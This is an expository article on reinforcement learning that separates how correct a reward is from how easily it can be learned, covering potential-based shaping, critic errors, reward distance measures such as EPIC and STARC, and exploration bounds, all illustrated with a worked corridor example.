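# Learnability of a reward signal as distinct from its correctness

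## Rewards, value functions and two questions about a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts toward behaviour that brings more reward. A designer usually specifies the task by writing the rule that produces these numbers. Many different rules can specify the same task, meaning that the same behaviour is best under all of them. However, a program may master the task quickly under one rule and make no progress under another.

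### States, actions and returns

Researchers formalise the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the learner picks an action. Transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action, determine the next state, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. The remaining ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. The return from a given moment is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

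G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose actions, often a probability for each action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

One example is a corridor of forty cells with a goal just past one end and a wall at the other. The learner can step toward the goal or away from it, and stepping into the wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal.

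The value function V gives the expected return from a state under some policy. Under the best policy, a learner n steps from the goal collects its single reward on the nth step, discounted n−1 times, so V(n) = 0.9^(n−1). V is therefore 1 when the learner is one step from the goal and 0.387 when it is ten steps away. The action value Q gives the expected return from taking a given action in a state and then following the policy. Moving away from the goal adds two steps, one out and one back, so the value of that action is 0.9^(n+1).

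The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses the advantage under an optimal policy, where the best action has advantage zero and any worse action has a negative advantage equal in size to the return lost by taking it. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In the corridor, it is 0.19 × 0.9^(n−1), so it shrinks with distance from the goal.

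| Steps from the goal | Value | Value of stepping away | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.009 |

### How a critic learns the values

The corridor is simple enough that we can work these numbers out by hand, but a learner has to estimate them from experience. Its learned approximation of the value function is called the critic.

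Most critics learn from the temporal-difference error. After a step that earned reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

The sum r + γV(next) contains one real reward, so it is normally a better guess than V(now), and training moves V(now) part of the way toward it. When the episode ends, V(next) is zero by definition.

Suppose the critic is a table with one entry per cell, all zero at the start, and each update changes an entry by half of the error δ. On the first walk, every error is 0 until the learner enters the goal. That step gives δ = 1, and the entry for the cell one step out rises to 0.5. On the next walk, the move from two steps out to one step out gives δ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for two steps out rises to 0.225. If the learner walks straight to the goal every time, the entry for ten steps out stays at zero until the tenth walk.

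Tables are impractical when the states are images or sensor streams, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, as the introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Training holds r + γV(next) fixed as a target and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared loss, δ². This causes problems that a table does not have, because all states share the same weights. An update meant for one cell also changes the estimates for others, and since the target contains the critic's own estimate, an error at one cell enters the targets for its neighbours and can spread from there.

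A critic can be wrong for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. First, it may be unable to represent the values. If it groups the corridor's cells into blocks of five and stores one number per block, stepping forward and stepping back from the middle of a block will look equally good, however much experience it gets. Second, it may be able to represent the values but not have fitted them yet, like the table after its first walk. Replaying that walk repeatedly would carry the values back to every cell it crossed. Third, the learner may have too little data. If it has never visited the far half of the corridor, or has data from only a few lucky trips, its critic can fit everything it has seen and still be badly wrong.

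*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) divides the error in a learned advantage function into approximation error, bias and sampling noise. Nobody can measure these parts exactly outside toy problems. Approximation error and bias depend partly on the unknown optimal policy, so the paper tracks a proxy computed at the best action a search could find.

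### Where the critic's errors reach the policy

Some learners, such as Q-learning, keep no separate policy. They estimate Q and take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. An error then does harm only if it changes which action has the highest estimate. According to *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026), an error can do this only in states where the action gap is at most twice the error's size. In the corridor, it takes an error of 0.095 to change the choice beside the goal, but less than 0.005 is enough thirty steps away. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed the learning rule to widen the gap, arguing that this reduces the effect of such errors on the chosen actions.

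A narrow gap also means that a wrong choice loses little value, a trade-off that *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) builds into its analysis. In the corridor, one wrong step thirty cells out loses only 0.009 if the learner behaves perfectly afterwards. But a learner that makes the same mistake every time it is in that cell never reaches the goal, and loses the whole 0.047.

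*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave strong experimental evidence that large differences in gap size between states hurt learners that approximate values. Its proposed explanation, which it left for further experiments to confirm, is that squared loss tends to spread error evenly over the states. An even spread is a poor fit for the corridor, where about twenty times more error is tolerable beside the goal than thirty steps away.

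Actor–critic methods keep an explicit policy, the actor, next to the critic. The temporal-difference error serves as a noisy estimate of the advantage of the action just taken, and the update is

change in policy weights = step size × δ × ∇ log π(action | state),

where the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. An error in V(now) shifts δ by the same amount whichever action the learner took, so it averages out and only adds noise. An error in V(next) does not average out, because different actions lead to different next states. Ten steps from the goal, the update has to tell a value of 0.430 on the near side from 0.349 on the far side. If the critic puts the near cell 0.05 too low and the far cell 0.05 too high, the policy learns to walk away from the goal.

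### Correctness, fidelity and learnability

Whether a reward is correct is a separate question from how easily an agent can learn from it. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls a reward correct if its optimal policy is the target policy, the behaviour the designer intends. Knox and colleagues similarly count a learned reward as equivalent to the true one if both have the same set of optimal policies.

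The corridor's goal reward is correct, and so is a reward of 1,000 for the goal, or of −1 for every step until the learner gets there. But if the designer adds 0.2, as encouragement, each time the learner enters the cell five steps from the goal, the reward is no longer correct, because shuttling back and forth from that cell brings a return of 0.947, while walking to the goal brings 0.656. Potential-based shaping adds hints without changing the best behaviour. Correctness also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 1, the original goal reward would give a return of 1 however long the learner took to reach the goal, so the straight walk would be no better than a detour.

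Correctness concerns only the best policy, which real learners often don't reach. Fidelity is how well a reward reflects its designers' preferences beyond which policy is best. A designer might prefer a robot that stands still to one that keeps ramming the far wall, but under the goal reward both failures earn 0. A reward that also penalized collisions would have the same optimal policy and higher fidelity. Two rewards can also have the same optimal policy in one corridor but different ones in another, such as one where the short route runs past something fragile.

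*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general problem. Designers' preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates them. A better learner does not solve this because, as Knox and colleagues point out, the objective limits even perfect optimisation.

Learnability is how quickly and accurately a given learner can learn from a reward. When Sowerby and colleagues sampled random rewards for one small grid and kept the correct ones, Q-learning learned much faster from some than from others. They measured learning by counting the steps on which the learner's preferred action matched the target policy, because total reward collected cannot be compared across different rewards.

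The same reward can be easy for one learner to use and nearly impossible for another. A planner that has the corridor's exact rules can compute the best policy from any correct reward, so learnability hardly matters for it. It can matter a great deal for programs that learn from experience. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied a reward by 1,000, which does not change which policy is best. With the enlarged reward, A2C, a standard actor–critic algorithm, scored 0.002 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is ideal play. Adding PopArt, which normalises the critic's targets, raised the score to 0.996. PopArt did not help with very small rewards, where A2C scored near zero with or without it.

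Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that keeps a memory of its past updates. On the simple game Catch, it scored at least 0.8 at every tested reward size, from a thousandth of normal to a thousand times normal. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that score only with rewards of normal size or larger. The rewards were the same in both cases, so a claim that a reward is easy to learn from needs to specify the learner.

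### Three causes of slow learning

When a learner trained on a correct reward does not improve, the cause may be its exploration, its critic or its policy gradients, and the learning curve can look much the same in each case.

Under the goal reward, a critic that starts at zero gives no guidance until the learner enters the goal by accident. A learner that starts at the far end of the forty-cell corridor and picks directions at random needs 1,640 steps on average to reach the goal, and doubling the corridor's length roughly quadruples that number. Exploration is harder still in the example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), which penalizes moving toward the distant reward. A learner that considers only the immediate reward when exploring is unlikely ever to learn the best policy there.

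A poor critic can stall a learner that explores adequately. One result from Luo looks like an example. A2C scored 0.996 on ordinary Catch but 0.0007 when Luo hid the signal that an episode had ended, although the game still reset as before. Adding a synthetic signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992. The end-of-episode signal sets V(next) to zero in the critic's target, so a corrupted target is the likely cause of the drop.

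A policy can learn slowly even with a perfect critic, because its policy gradient can be weak. If a standard softmax policy steps toward the goal with probability p, the expected gradient on its preference between the two actions is p(1 − p) times the difference in their values. When that difference is 0.074, the gradient is 0.018 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0007 at p = 0.01, so a policy that already strongly favors the wrong action hardly changes.

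One useful check is whether the learner ever found the reward. Luo did this on DeepSea, a test grid of adjustable depth in which only a long run of right moves reaches the reward, with 12,000 episodes per run. At depth 12, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 0.889. At depth 14, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but ended with a success rate of zero. Failure to find the reward can hardly explain all of the result at depth 14, though a few chance encounters with the reward may still have given the critic too little data.

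*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) expresses the same idea as a formula. It compares the agent with an imaginary player that makes the best possible use of what the agent has discovered so far. The maximum return minus the imaginary player's return is the part of the agent's shortfall due to exploration, and the imaginary player's return minus the agent's own is the part due to exploitation. If an agent has already walked the corridor to the goal but still wanders, its shortfall is due entirely to exploitation.

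Either critic errors or weak gradients could still explain slow learning. In a task small enough to solve exactly, an experimenter can separate the two by replacing the critic with the true values. If a learner that has already found the reward still improves slowly with the true values, critic errors are not the cause.

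## What the invariance theorems guarantee and what they leave out

A designer can make a reward easier to learn from by adding smaller rewards as hints. These hints can change which policy is optimal, as the 0.2 bonus in the corridor did by making it best for the learner to collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that never changes which policies are optimal. Their theorem gives a large family of equally correct rewards, some of which can be much easier to learn from than others.

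### The shaping theorem

The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and leaving it brings a penalty at least as large. The corridor bonus becomes harmless in this form. If Φ is 0.222 in the cell five steps from the goal and 0 elsewhere, entering that cell still adds 0.2 to the reward, but leaving it subtracts 0.222.

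The proof takes a few lines. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[(r + F) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q − Φ. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them don't change.

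The shift by Φ holds for every policy, optimal or not, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Klassen's slides use a bicycle to show what can go wrong when a bonus isn't based on potentials. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 on each round trip and earns the most by never reaching the goal. With potentials that rise by 3 per state, the step back loses an extra 3 and the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal without penalizing it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

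Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) restate the theorem's converse in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. For any added term that is not potential-based, there is some reward and some transition probabilities for which no policy is optimal both with and without the term. So for a designer who doesn't know the dynamics, potential-based terms are the only additive hints that are always safe.

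A designer who knows the right actions has more freedom. In the corridor the right action is always the step toward the goal, so we could give 0 for every step toward it and −1 for every step away. This wrong-step penalty is correct, but no combination of shaping and scaling turns the goal reward into it.

### Episodes that end

The theorem needs an extra condition when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

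shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The potential of the first state is the same whatever the learner does, but the potential of the last state is a problem because the learner's actions affect where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the goal with no reward of its own has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

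The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Withholding the shaping reward on the final step is not enough, because the potentials one step earlier can cause the same distortion. If a time limit ends the episode, the state the learner is in at that moment also gets potential zero for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others.

Adding a constant to every reward can break the guarantee in a task that ends. In a task that never ends, it is harmless because it amounts to shaping with a constant potential. Suppose the designer adds 1 to the corridor's goal reward at every step. From ten steps out, walking straight to the goal now brings a return of 6.90, while never arriving brings 10. The new reward equals −8 times the goal reward plus shaping with Φ = −10 outside the goal, and the negative multiplier reverses the ranking of policies.

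### Three rewards for one corridor

Suppose the learner is ten steps from the goal, with room to step back, and γ is still 0.9. We can compare three correct rewards: the goal reward; a penalty of 1 for every step, including the last; and the goal reward shaped with its own optimal values as the potential, so that Φ(n) = 0.9^(n−1) at n steps from the goal and 0 at the goal.

| Reward | Value | Value of stepping away | Action gap |
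|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.074 |
| Step penalty | −6.51 | −7.18 | 0.66 |
| Goal reward shaped by its optimal values | 0 | −0.074 | 0.074 |

Under the third reward, every step toward the goal earns 0 and a step away earns minus the action gap. The optimal value is 0 in every cell, and the learner receives the penalty for a mistake immediately. Computing this potential requires the solution to the task, but Klassen notes that a practical alternative is to use a rough estimate of the optimal values. Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time and each step earned −1. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and they also tried half that value.

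The step penalty equals nine times the goal reward plus shaping with Φ = 10 on every non-goal cell, although it looks like a different kind of reward. An ordinary step earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last step earns 9 + 0 − 10 = −1.

So the larger action gap under the step penalty comes entirely from the multiplier. The larger gap is not obviously an advantage, because the values also span a range nine times as wide, from −9.85 to −1 over the forty cells, compared with 0.016 to 1 under the goal reward. It does not help a critic whose errors grow in proportion to its targets.

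Shaping and scaling also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps, so all three rewards have the kind of unevenness that was harmful in the experiments with logarithmic mapping. Evening out the gaps therefore requires a reward that shaping and scaling can't produce from any of these three, such as the wrong-step penalty, under which the gap is 1 in every cell.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

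For a learner that keeps its values in a table, shaping is equivalent to changing the table's initial values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learners with the same sequence of experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with values Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

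The proof is by induction. At the start, neither table has changed. If both have changed by the same amounts so far, the next error is the same for both, because the shaping reward in one learner's error matches the extra potentials in the other's table. The changes therefore stay equal, and the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common ways of choosing actions, including taking the best action, taking it with occasional random moves, and softmax, depend only on differences between action values, so the two learners behave identically under any of them.

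This explains much of the step penalty's effect on exploration. A learner that starts at zero under the step penalty behaves like one that receives nine times the goal reward and starts at 10 in every non-goal cell. No policy can earn more than 9 there, so the starting values are optimistic. Suppose each update changes an entry by half the error. The first ordinary step gives both learners an error of −1, so the first learner's entry falls from 0 to −0.5 and the second's from 10 to 9.5. The action just tried now has a lower value than the untried one, so a greedy learner takes the untried one on its next visit.

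Under the goal reward, by contrast, an agent whose initial values are zero searches blindly. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that in deterministic tasks this can make the search take exponential rather than polynomial time.

The advantage depends on both the reward and the starting values. A learner that starts its table at −10 under the step penalty searches blindly again, while one that starts at 1.2 under the plain goal reward explores optimistically. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora advises initialising the table with the potential and leaving the reward unchanged.

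A poorly chosen potential can do harm in the same way, by making the starting values pessimistic. R-max, for example, assumes that any action it has not tried enough leads to the best possible outcome. Shaping preserves this optimism in R-max and similar learners if Φ(s) is at least the optimal value in every state, a sufficient condition that Grześ attributes to Asmuth and colleagues.

### What shaping changes for a critic

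Actor–critic methods have a similar identity. If the reward gains a shaping term and the critic shifts by −Φ at the same time, the temporal-difference error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

When the critic's estimate shifts from V to V − Φ, the potentials cancel and the actor receives the same updates as it would without shaping. Shaping can therefore affect actor-critic methods only when the critic does not make this shift, either because it starts from a different initial estimate or because it cannot represent V − Φ.

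Shaping therefore does nothing for a learner with a perfect critic. It leaves the action gaps unchanged, so a policy that strongly favors the wrong action changes just as slowly. Multiplying the reward by nine would make the gradient nine times larger, which has the same effect as making the step size nine times larger.

Shaping can matter a great deal when the critic is imperfect. The critic that stores one number for each block of five cells produces the same error for a step forward and a step back in the middle of a block under the goal reward. If that reward is shaped by its optimal values, the correct critic is zero everywhere, which the block critic can represent exactly. The error is then 0 for a step forward and minus the action gap for a step back. These are the true advantages, and the learner gets them from its first step if the critic starts at zero.

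A different potential makes the same critic fail. Suppose Φ is 1 in the cell eleven steps out and 0 everywhere else, and the critic stores the average of the correct values in each block. Without shaping, this critic picks the right action ten steps out. With shaping, stepping back from there earns an immediate 0.9, but the critic averages the lower value that should cancel this bonus over five cells. Stepping back then looks 0.54 better than stepping forward, when it is really 0.074 worse. Eleven steps out, the critic favors stepping forward, so the learner moves back and forth between the two cells. The theorem still holds, since the straight walk is still optimal and a table could learn the correct values, but this learner cannot use the reward.

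Wiewiora left the effect of shaping on learners with restricted representations as an open question, which later trials with neural networks took up.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Calling two rewards "equivalent" can mean that they have the same optimal policies, the same ranking of all policies, or the same action values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward preserve its optimal policies and which preserve its action values. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes preserve the ranking of policies.

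| What two rewards share | Changes that preserve it | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| All action values | Moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each action fixed | Adding a random bonus or penalty that averages zero |
| The ranking of all policies | The change above, potential-based shaping and positive multipliers | Goal reward and step penalty |
| The optimal policies | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state | Goal reward and wrong-step penalty |

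Even rewards with identical action values can differ in learnability. Suppose every cell has a lamp that is on at random half the time, and the designer adds 10 to the reward when the learner arrives and the lamp is on, and subtracts 10 when it is off. The added reward averages zero, so every action value stays the same. But ten steps from the goal, the learner would need to try each action about 37,000 times just to reduce the noise in the comparison to the size of the action gap.

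The ranking of policies matters because real learners usually stop short of the optimum. Suppose two half-trained policies start thirty steps from the goal. The first steps the wrong way a tenth of the time but always reaches the goal eventually. The second never reaches it, because it turns back every time it gets to the last cell before the goal. Under the goal reward their returns are 0.024 and 0, which is the right order. Under the wrong-step penalty they are −0.98 and −0.25, so the policy that never arrives scores higher. This happens because discounting shrinks the penalties for the second policy's late mistakes more than those for the first policy's early ones.

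A learner that reached the optimum would be unaffected, but one that stopped early could end up with the worse policy, as could a designer who chose between saved policies by their return. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend preserving the whole order of policies, because in practice the learning algorithm often isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The wrong-step penalty makes the action gaps more even than the goal reward does, but it reduces fidelity.

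Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but not always the ranking of individual episodes. When the goal reward is shaped by its optimal values, a perfect walk has a return of 0 whether it starts two steps from the goal or thirty, while the plain goal reward gives the shorter walk a higher return. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping preserves preferences between lotteries over episodes only if the potential is the same in every starting state. This could matter when people judge behaviour by comparing episodes with different starting points.

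Two rewards that share optimal policies in one environment can also have different optimal policies when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

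### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare a learned reward with the true one without training a policy on it. Training takes a lot of computation, and a bad result could mean either that the reward is wrong or that the algorithm failed to optimise a good one. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, is meant to assess the reward separately from the training algorithm.

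EPIC first replaces each reward R with a standardised version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward for leaving s by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive multipliers, so rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling have a distance of 0. Opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

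In a task where an agent moves along a line toward the origin, the EPIC distance between a sparse reward and a shaped, dense version of it was below 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between whole-episode returns was 0.56, because the starting position varied.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts training success by training policies in a maze on the true reward, four learned rewards and "Mirage", a reward they designed to make the distance misleading. They scored every policy by the true reward, averaging over nine runs, and repeated the training in a maze with the wall moved. The distances below use transitions from random behaviour, and returns closer to zero are better.

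| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return in original maze | Return in changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
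| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, EPIC clearly separates the two that worked from the two that failed. This is good evidence that EPIC detects badly wrong rewards, but the evidence comes from only a few rewards in one kind of maze, and the finer ordering is less reliable. In the changed maze, policies trained on the true reward did worse on average than policies trained on the reward learned from preferences. The difference may be noise, but no measure of distance from the true reward could have predicted it.

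The Mirage reward shows a different weakness. It matches the true reward except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour almost never reaches that state, so the measured distance between the two rewards is tiny. When Gleave and colleagues mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397.

The method that learned the two rewards from demonstrations also trained a policy alongside each one. Those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions the original policies took. The usefulness of a learned reward can therefore depend on the learner's initial policy, even though its EPIC distance is fixed for any given set of transitions.

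Skalse and colleagues also found theoretical gaps in EPIC. It can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. It bounds how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, but the bound depends on the numerical size of the reward and not on the range of returns that policies can achieve. A loss can therefore be small relative to the reward's size and still cover most of that range.

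Their STARC distances fix this by also removing differences that come from moving reward between possible next states. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version in which 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means no relation. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart on this scale.

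Skalse and colleagues compared the distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. They defined lost return using the optimal policies, so the test measures how well the distances predict the consequences of a wrong reward, but it does not measure whether a learner would reach the optimum.

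STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a randomly shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. They think this probably happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. Their general method for large environments relies on a learned value function, so a potential that is hard for a critic to fit could plausibly distort the estimate too.

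Refining these distances cannot make them measure learnability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that any distance that bounds the worst-case loss from both sides must be zero exactly when two rewards rank policies identically. Any such distance between the corridor's goal reward and its step penalty is therefore zero, even though a Q-learner whose values start at zero searches without guidance under the goal reward and systematically under the step penalty.

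## Proofs about how fast and how well a reward can be learned

Proofs can show how much equally correct rewards differ in learnability. Some count the steps a learner needs, and others bound how accurately a limited critic can represent the values a reward produces.

### Exponential and polynomial search

Suppose a wrong step anywhere in the forty-cell corridor sends the learner back to the far end. Under the goal reward, a learner whose table starts at zero picks directions at random until it first enters the goal. It needs forty correct steps in a row, which takes 2⁴¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.2 trillion. Each extra cell roughly doubles this average.

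Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that uninformed learners can need exponential time. They prove that the same algorithms become tractable after a simple change to the task's representation or to the initial values. The journal version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), identifies the change as a penalty for every action.

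We can check the effect in the resetting corridor with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 1, and updates that replace an entry with its target. The learner always takes the action with the highest entry. No entry can fall below minus the fewest steps needed to finish, starting with that action. These step counts run from 1 to 40 for the right steps and are 41 for each wrong step, for a total of 2,460.

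The sum of all the entries minus the best entry in the learner's current cell starts at 0, falls by exactly 1 whenever the learner changes cell, and never rises. This difference cannot go below −2,460, so the learner changes cell at most 2,460 times before it reaches the goal. The only other steps are wrong steps at the far end, which leave the learner where it is. Each lowers its own entry by 1, so there are at most 41. The learner therefore reaches the goal within 2,501 steps.

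Koenig and Simmons prove tight worst-case bounds, which are smaller if the learner knows something about the layout in advance. How much the penalty helps depends on the dynamics. In the ordinary corridor, random search takes only 1,640 steps, so the penalty can save far fewer steps there.

### A factor of two for optimistic learners

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, studied how shaping can affect a learner designed to be optimistic. Their main example is UCRL2, which keeps confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability and plans as if the most favourable environment consistent with its data were the real one. Rewards are not discounted, and regret is the best possible average reward per step times the number of steps, minus the reward the learner collected.

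Earlier regret bounds for UCRL2 depended on the diameter of the environment, which is the expected length of the quickest trip between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter ignores rewards, so it cannot distinguish one reward from another. Dai and Walter replace it with the maximum expected hitting cost:

κ = max over s, s′ of min over policies of E[sum of (r_max − r) until the learner reaches s′ from s].

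Each step costs the difference between the highest possible reward and the reward received, so a long trip through well-rewarded states is cheap. With S states, A actions and T steps, UCRL2's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 · max(1, κ) · S · √(A T log(T/δ)).

The hitting cost matters because it limits how much better one state can look than another in the learner's optimistic model. A learner in the worse state could always travel to the better one at a hitting cost of at most κ.

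One of their examples has two states. Each step earns 0.89 in the first and 0.90 in the second, whether or not the learner tries to switch. An attempt to switch succeeds 5% of the time, so a trip takes 20 steps on average. The expected cost is 2.2 from the first state to the second and 2.0 in the other direction, and κ is 2.2. Adding a potential of 0.1 to the second state makes the expected cost 2.1 in both directions. It also makes the immediate rewards informative. Trying to switch now earns 0.895 on average in either state, compared with 0.89 for staying in the first and 0.90 for staying in the second.

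Shaping cannot do much more than this. A potential adds to the cost of the return trip whatever it subtracts from the cost of the outward trip, so the round-trip cost stays at 4.2 and the direction with the higher cost must account for at least 2.1. Dai and Walter prove that, in general, shaping can at most halve or double κ. It comes close to halving κ when the original cost of the return trip is close to zero.

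The theorem requires κ to be finite and the best average reward to be below r_max. The framework also requires shaped rewards to stay between 0 and r_max, which can rule out shaping entirely. In the corridor, moving in either direction between neighbouring cells earns 0, so any difference in potential between them would make the shaped reward negative in one direction.

This limit is compatible with the exponential improvement in the resetting corridor. The step penalty helps a zero-initialised Q-learner because it makes untried actions look better than tried ones. UCRL2 favours uncertain actions under any reward, so shaping can improve it much less. The factor of two also applies to κ in an upper bound, so actual regret could change by more or less. Dai and Walter think shaping may matter more for discounted returns or for learners that explore by occasional random moves. They recommend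 first writing a reward that specifies the task faithfully, then adding any further knowledge through a potential.

### Potentials of known quality

A potential can speed up learning more when the learner also knows something about how accurate it is. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses a guess h at the optimal values to shorten the learner's planning horizon. In effect, the learner trains on the shaped reward r + γh(s′) − h(s), but with a discount factor smaller than γ. If h equals the optimal values, the discount factor can be zero, because the learner only has to compare immediate shaped rewards.

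The invariance theorem does not apply to this method, because the learner's discount factor differs from the one in the shaping term. Suppose h is 1.5 times the optimal values and the learner's discount factor is zero. When the learner is one step from the goal, entering it earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stepping away earns −0.285, so the learner steps away. If h is half the optimal values, the same two actions earn 0.5 and −0.095, so the learner enters the goal.

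Cheng and colleagues call a guess h "improvable" if, in every state s, some action gives r + γh(s′) of at least h(s). The halved values meet this condition, but the inflated ones fail it beside the goal, where h is 1.5, entering the goal gives 1, and stepping away gives 1.215. A policy that acts greedily on an improvable guess earns at least h(s) from every state, so a cautious guess is safer than an inflated one.

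In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues use a guess at the optimal value of each state to reduce exploration. They assume that the optimal value lies between the guess and β times the guess, for a known β. The upper bound limits how good any state can be. If the bound for a side branch is 0.2 and the learner can already earn 0.387 elsewhere, it can stop exploring that branch. The closer β is to 1, the more of the environment the learner can skip. This can reduce exploration by far more than a factor of two, but someone has to supply β, and a value that is too low could make the learner skip the best route.

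### Simple rewards with complicated values

All the learners so far could store a separate number for every state. A critic that cannot do this faces another difficulty, because a simple reward can have a very complicated value function.

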